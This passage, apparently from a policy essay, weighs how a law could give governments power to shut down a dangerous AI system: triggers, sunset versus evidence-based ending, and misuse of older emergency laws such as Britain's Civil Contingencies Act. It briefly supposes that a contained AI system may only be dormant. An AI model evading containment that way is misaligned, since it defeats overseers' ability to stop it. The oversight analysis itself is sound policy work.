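The trigger is the hardest limit to write. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an AI catastrophe as one that could kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage, which it notes is consistent with both California's definition of catastrophic risk and China's most severe category of natural disaster. A threshold based on actual deaths or losses would be easy to verify but would take effect only after the harm. Using warning signs instead would allow earlier action, but they are easier to dispute and usually appear first inside the company. In June, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked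 the alert because nobody outside knew about it. Cato answers that a governor could still act in the first hours and face scrutiny afterward. That seems workable as long as the first measures are narrow and easy to undo.

Cato and Sobel also end the emergency differently. One sets a date, and the other requires evidence that the danger has passed. Relying on a date alone would be risky because, as Gruetzemacher argues, a contained system may only be dormant. But if the power ended only on evidence, a minister could keep it for years by never accepting that the danger had passed. A law could use both. The minister's authority to issue new orders would lapse after a few weeks unless legislators renewed it, while a particular system would stay off until an independent examiner or a court was satisfied that it was safe to restart.

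Limits on a new power are also of little use if officials can choose an older one. Britain already has the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the Cabinet Office is reviewing in its *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*. The Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Ministers might be able to close a data centre this way, which is perhaps why Clement-Jones says only that the government lacks a *clear* power to do so. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers relied on other laws instead, and critics complained that those laws gave Parliament less control. The American government's use of export controls in June was similar. A law that creates a limited shutdown power would therefore also have to bar officials from using broader powers to do the same thing.
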